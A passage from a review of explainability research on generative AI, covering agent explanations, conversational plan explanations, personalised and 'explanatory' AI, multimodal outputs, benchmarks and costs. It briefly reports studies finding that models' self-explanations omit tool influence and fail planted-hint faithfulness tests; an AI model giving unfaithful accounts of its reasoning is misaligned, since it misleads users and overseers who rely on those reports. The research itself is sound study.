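Kumarage and Saarela, who wrote the Jyväskylä review, make the strongest case for new methods. SHAP, LIME and similar tools assume that a system gives roughly the same output each time, and they look for the features that led to that output. Generative models sample their outputs, so Kumarage and Saarela want methods that deal directly with probabilities and internal representations. Schneider also wants new methods, but asks researchers to make the old ones computationally efficient enough for large models too. Reinhard and his co-authors ask how existing designs could work in a conversation, and call for new kinds of explanation for agents.

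Randomness alone is a weak reason to abandon older methods. Goethals and colleagues adapted one to explain why a property was common by scoring a batch of outputs instead of a single output. Adapting a method is harder when there is no single property to score, as with a long series of actions.

Kumarage and Saarela also ask for methods designed for generation. They want methods that work on every kind of generative model too, and expect those to take more than five years. The two goals are hard to combine because the more closely a method fits one design, the less likely it is to work on another. DAAM, for example, relies on a component of Stable Diffusion, and newer image generators needed a different technique.

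Researchers have started on some of these requests. The roadmap's priorities for the first two years include making models more interpretable during training, and Guide Labs released such a model, Steerling-8B, a month after the review came out. Schneider called the study of models' inner workings a promising frontier, and researchers in that field have since produced attribution graphs and written descriptions of activations. However, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus in 2025 from understanding networks completely to work with more immediate practical uses, and Anthropic's team did the same in December 2026.

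### Whole interactions and agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. In 2024, Schneider found no technique that explicitly focused on a whole interaction, though he thought models' self-explanations might be used for this. In 2026, Reinhard and his co-authors still listed explanations for agents and groups of agents as open questions.

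In their example, a radiologist gives a chest X-ray to several agents. One marks a suspicious mass, and another says the mass would look less dangerous if its edges were smoother. The radiologist has to judge the whole system from these separate explanations, which may conflict or be too many to read. Few of the 107 experiments tested combinations of explanations.

A log of an agent's steps doesn't show which step mattered. Suppose the woman with heartburn asks an agent to book an appointment, and it books the wrong clinic. An engineer could restore the run as it stood after each step, let the agent finish 20 times from there, and count the wrong bookings. With invented numbers:

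| Restarted after the agent | Wrong clinic |
|---|---|
| Read her request | 2 of 20 |
| Listed her old emails | 3 of 20 |
| Opened an email from 2019 | 17 of 20 |
| Checked the clinic's calendar | 18 of 20 |

The old email is probably the cause. But if the calendar alone would have led to the same mistake, this table would not show it, because the error was already common by then.

Running the agent 20 times from each of four restart points takes 80 partial runs, and restarting from every step of a 500-step run would take 10,000. The engineer also can't send real emails or make real payments 20 times, so the agent would need simulated tools. Prompting the agent to explain its actions takes much less work, but Gema and colleagues found that models' explanations are less likely to mention the influence of material that comes from a tool.

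Explaining a whole interaction also means explaining the person's side of it, which an engineer can't rerun from a chosen step the way they can the agent's. Schneider points out that people's attitudes and the system's speed and interface all affect how an exchange goes.

### Explanation as a dialogue

Schneider also asked for explanations that respond to users' questions in real time. Earlier reviews summarised in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* found that most explanations were still static, although interactive designs were becoming more common.

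Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that discusses plans with its users. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match both happen in the evening. A planning program works out two things:

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that can't all be met, although any smaller selection from the group can. Here it is {cook, match}.
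- A minimal correction set is a group of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest possible, with none dropped needlessly. Here it is either {cook} or {match}.

One language model identifies what kind of question the parent is asking and which goals it concerns. The planning program calculates the answer, and another language model puts it into plain English. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system replies that the parent would have to drop the match.

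The reason therefore comes from an exact calculation, which makes it more trustworthy than a self-explanation. The translation can still go wrong. The system correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. They did not measure whether its written summaries were accurate.

In a pilot study, non-specialists often struggled to think of questions. They asked a narrow range of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore added a model that suggests up to three questions at each stage.

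They then gave 131 people a harder version of the task, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts among them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination. One group could type questions or pick suggested ones, while the other chose from fixed question templates.

| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |
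| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Found the best combination | 10 | 9 |

People in the conversation group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful, but their scores were not significantly better. The standard error of the difference in scores is

√(4.3² / 66 + 4.4² / 65) ≈ 0.76

where 4.3 and 4.4 are the standard deviations of the two groups. A rough 95% interval runs from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. It had no group without explanations, because an earlier experiment had already compared explanations of this kind with none.

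Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The researchers see this as a sign that greater use of the conversation helped people, but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and tried harder.

The suggestions accounted for 61.7% of the questions in the conversation group, but they may not have widened the range of questions. That group relied heavily on asking whether a goal could be added, probably because the system often suggested asking whether any other goals would fit. A system that suggests questions also influences which ones people never ask. If the heartburn chatbot suggested "What causes heartburn?" but never "Would a man of seventy get the same advice?", few users would learn that age mattered.

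### Explanations for different people

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The researchers also observed the nursing staff, who would tolerate more detail on quiet evening shifts but wanted only the main point when they were busy. One staff member described four trainees from India who still had trouble with German.

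One expert called the personalisation of older tools such as SHAP and LIME "virtually non-existent", beyond perhaps changing a colour in a plot. A language model can rewrite an explanation in Hindi or for a beginner within seconds, but another expert pointed out that it lacks reliable information about what the user knows. Either the user has to provide that information or the model has to infer it, and inferring it well may require collecting more data about the person.

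Personalisation can also do harm. Meske and colleagues warn that simplifying an explanation for a beginner may remove an important caveat, and beginners are the least able to notice the omission. They cite research in which junior doctors benefited from firmer guidance while senior doctors preferred suggestions. But firm wording might also discourage junior doctors from questioning a wrong recommendation, so a test should include some wrong recommendations.

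Explanations for different readers could reasonably vary in wording and detail, but they should give the same causes. If the woman's age affected the chatbot's advice, both she and her doctor should be able to find that out, even if their explanations word it differently.

### "Explanatory AI"

Meske and colleagues go further and propose a different purpose for explanations. They say explainable AI mainly aims to answer "How did the model arrive at this output?", whereas what they call Explanatory AI aims to answer "Why does this make sense?" For example, a system that recommends changing a patient's medication might show scores of +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. A nurse would get more from an explanation of how poor kidney function affects the drug and what that means for this patient.

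Such a system could explain a subject by itself or translate another AI system's output for the people who have to act on it. Meske and colleagues present these systems as an addition to explainable AI, because developers and auditors still need to know how a model works.

This is mostly justification in the sense used for the heartburn reply, so it may have nothing to do with what caused the advice. The experts in the study raised a similar worry. One said that moving away from the model's own numbers increases the risk, because nobody knows where the information comes from.

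Meske and colleagues respond by separating five requirements:

| Requirement | Question |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the explanation make sense to this user? |
| Fidelity | Does it match what it claims to be based on? |
| Truthfulness | Are its facts correct? |
| Domain validity | Does it agree with accepted professional knowledge? |
| Actionability | Does it help someone make a responsible decision? |

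Plausibility can't make up for a failure on fidelity, truthfulness or domain validity. An explanation may leave out secondary factors, but it must never give a reason that its basis doesn't support. The system should normally withhold any explanation it can't verify, or mark it as unverified.

This is a good answer for some systems. If a separate program calculates the medication dose, fidelity means that the factors in the explanation determined the dose, and engineers can test this by changing those factors. If the system explains a subject by itself, fidelity means only that its claims match its sources. It doesn't cover the internal computation of the language model that writes the text.

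This matters for the heartburn chatbot because the same model gives the advice and writes the explanation. If its makers treated it as a system that explains a subject, it could cite the health service's page correctly and meet all five requirements, even if it recommended a doctor for every symptom. If they treated the advice as an AI decision, they would have to show what caused it, which researchers have not worked out how to do. The rule about unverified explanations would then exclude much of what chatbots say about themselves. At the very least, a chatbot should state which kind of explanation it is giving, such as "This is the medical case for seeing a doctor, not a record of how I chose this advice."

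The evidence for the proposal is also thin. The nursing staff never asked how an algorithm worked, which Meske and colleagues take as support for their approach. But Sun and colleagues observed in their programming workshops that people usually ask "why" after a surprising or suspicious output. A nurse who had just received a dangerous recommendation might want to know how the system produced it. Meske and colleagues drew mock-ups of five products but have not built or tested any, and they say they have no evidence that Explanatory AI improves understanding, decisions or safety.

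### Video, audio and 3D

Schneider called explanations for video, 3D content and actions "urgently needed". *Explainable Generative AI* covers some research beyond text and pictures, including a study on music generation and one on designing pedestrian bridges. The review still lists methods for mixed media as future work, and its roadmap includes benchmarks for them as a goal for the first two years.

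Part of the difficulty is that a prompt and its output take different forms. In a prompt for a film, a word such as "gloomy" may affect the lighting, the music and the pace together, and many steps of generation contribute to each.

Video would also require many more heatmaps. DAAM makes one map per word for a picture, so a 15-word prompt gives 15 maps. A ten-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, so it would need 3,600. Even a viewer who read them all would learn only where each word applied, and might want to know why a car turned left after four seconds. In a song, a heatmap could mark only stretches of time or bands of pitch. A 3D chair has to look right from every side, so an explanation based on one view could miss a fault.

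Schneider also wanted explanations that combine forms, such as text with pictures. He cites a 2018 study in which written and visual justifications improved each other. However, Meske and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that combining numbers and words increased people's blind trust in AI, although numbers alone could help them spot errors. Combining forms may therefore improve explanations but still lead to worse decisions.

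### Which properties deserve an explanation?

Schneider says it isn't clear which aspects of a text or image to explain, and suggests that software could automatically choose those that would satisfy the user, those that are most surprising, or those that affect the audience most.

The first aim is risky, because a system that selects for satisfaction will tend to avoid awkward facts. Surprise is easier to defend and to measure. Suppose that 95% of the chatbot's replies to health questions have a cautious tone, and 20% recommend a doctor. The surprise of each property in bits is −log₂ of its frequency:

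| Property of the reply | Frequency | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Recommends a doctor | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| Uses the word "gullet" | 1% | 6.64 bits |

The measure correctly ranks the recommendation above the tone, but it ranks an odd word above both. It would also never select a fault that occurs in every reply. Software would need to combine surprise with importance to the user, and importance is a judgement about their situation rather than a statistic.

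Methods developed since 2024 mostly leave it to a person to choose what to explain. Goethals and colleagues explain one property at a time, but someone has to name the property and supply a classifier that detects it. Meske and colleagues suggest showing what matters for the user's decision and hiding the rest behind a button, though they admit that the hidden part could contain a warning a professional needs.

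Even when explanations are exact, a system has to select which ones to show. The harder planning task had 313 possible correction sets, too many for a full list to be helpful. Fouilhé and colleagues mention choosing by size or by the user's ranking of goals. Choosing the smallest set could mean telling a parent to drop the goal that matters most to the family.

### Shared benchmarks

Schneider left evaluation out of his survey, and none of his twelve research directions is about shared tests. He does explain that such tests are difficult because it is hard to score an explanation of a generated summary if nobody can score the summary itself automatically.

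Kumarage and Saarela want public test datasets within a year or two and international standards for explanation quality later. They ask for tests that cover both the accuracy of an explanation and its effect on people. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Pannasch, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, also describes current evaluation as rather technical and not focused enough on users' needs. The experiments that Reinhard and his co-authors reviewed use inconsistent categories of explanation, which makes their results hard to combine.

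Researchers have tests that others could reuse, such as the planted hints for chains of thought and the pairs of similar cases that Mayne and colleagues used, but they haven't agreed on how to score them. This may be one reason why Anthropic and Young got such different results for DeepSeek-R1. A shared benchmark would have to standardize the hints, the judge and what counts as acknowledging a hint.

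An evaluation of explanations should report faithfulness and usefulness separately. An explanation that scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for faithfulness has the same average as one that scores 0.6 for both. A developer looking for a fault would want the more faithful explanation, while someone choosing a film might prefer the more useful one.

### What explaining costs

The agendas name three main drawbacks of explanation. The first is the computation required. *Explainable Generative AI* reports that many techniques need too much computation for real-time or large-scale use, and that companies rarely use them in finished products. Testing a 30-word prompt word by word, with 600 generations in total, would multiply a company's computing by about 600 if done for every reply. Doing it only when a user asks, say for one reply in a thousand, would add about 60%. This favours explaining replies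 on request and checking a sample of replies for general faults.

A second drawback of explanations is that they can reveal trade secrets. Schneider gives the example of a customer-support system that needs to know how a product works but must not reveal how the company makes it. Competitors may also train their own models on explanations. This risk is a stronger reason to hide full step-by-step reasoning than to hide which web page an answer came from, because a competitor learns very little from a link. Secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone else. Liao and Vaughan describe the private ownership of most powerful models as an obstacle to transparency that may not go away without regulation, and note that companies are under pressure to release products quickly.

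The third drawback is that people may use an explanation to exploit the system, as buyers did when a negotiating model's explanations revealed its criteria. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether people can change the outcome without changing the facts. An applicant who learns that a lender rejected them because of unpaid debts has to pay off the debts to benefit, but a thief who learns that a fraud detector ignores payments under £50 can just make smaller payments.

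Both risks are small for the heartburn chatbot, because the woman gains nothing by tricking it into recommending a doctor and the medical reasons are already public. A company that cites security to avoid explaining health advice should therefore have to say who would exploit the explanation, and how. Where the risk is real, as with fraud, the company could give the full explanation to an auditor bound by confidentiality.
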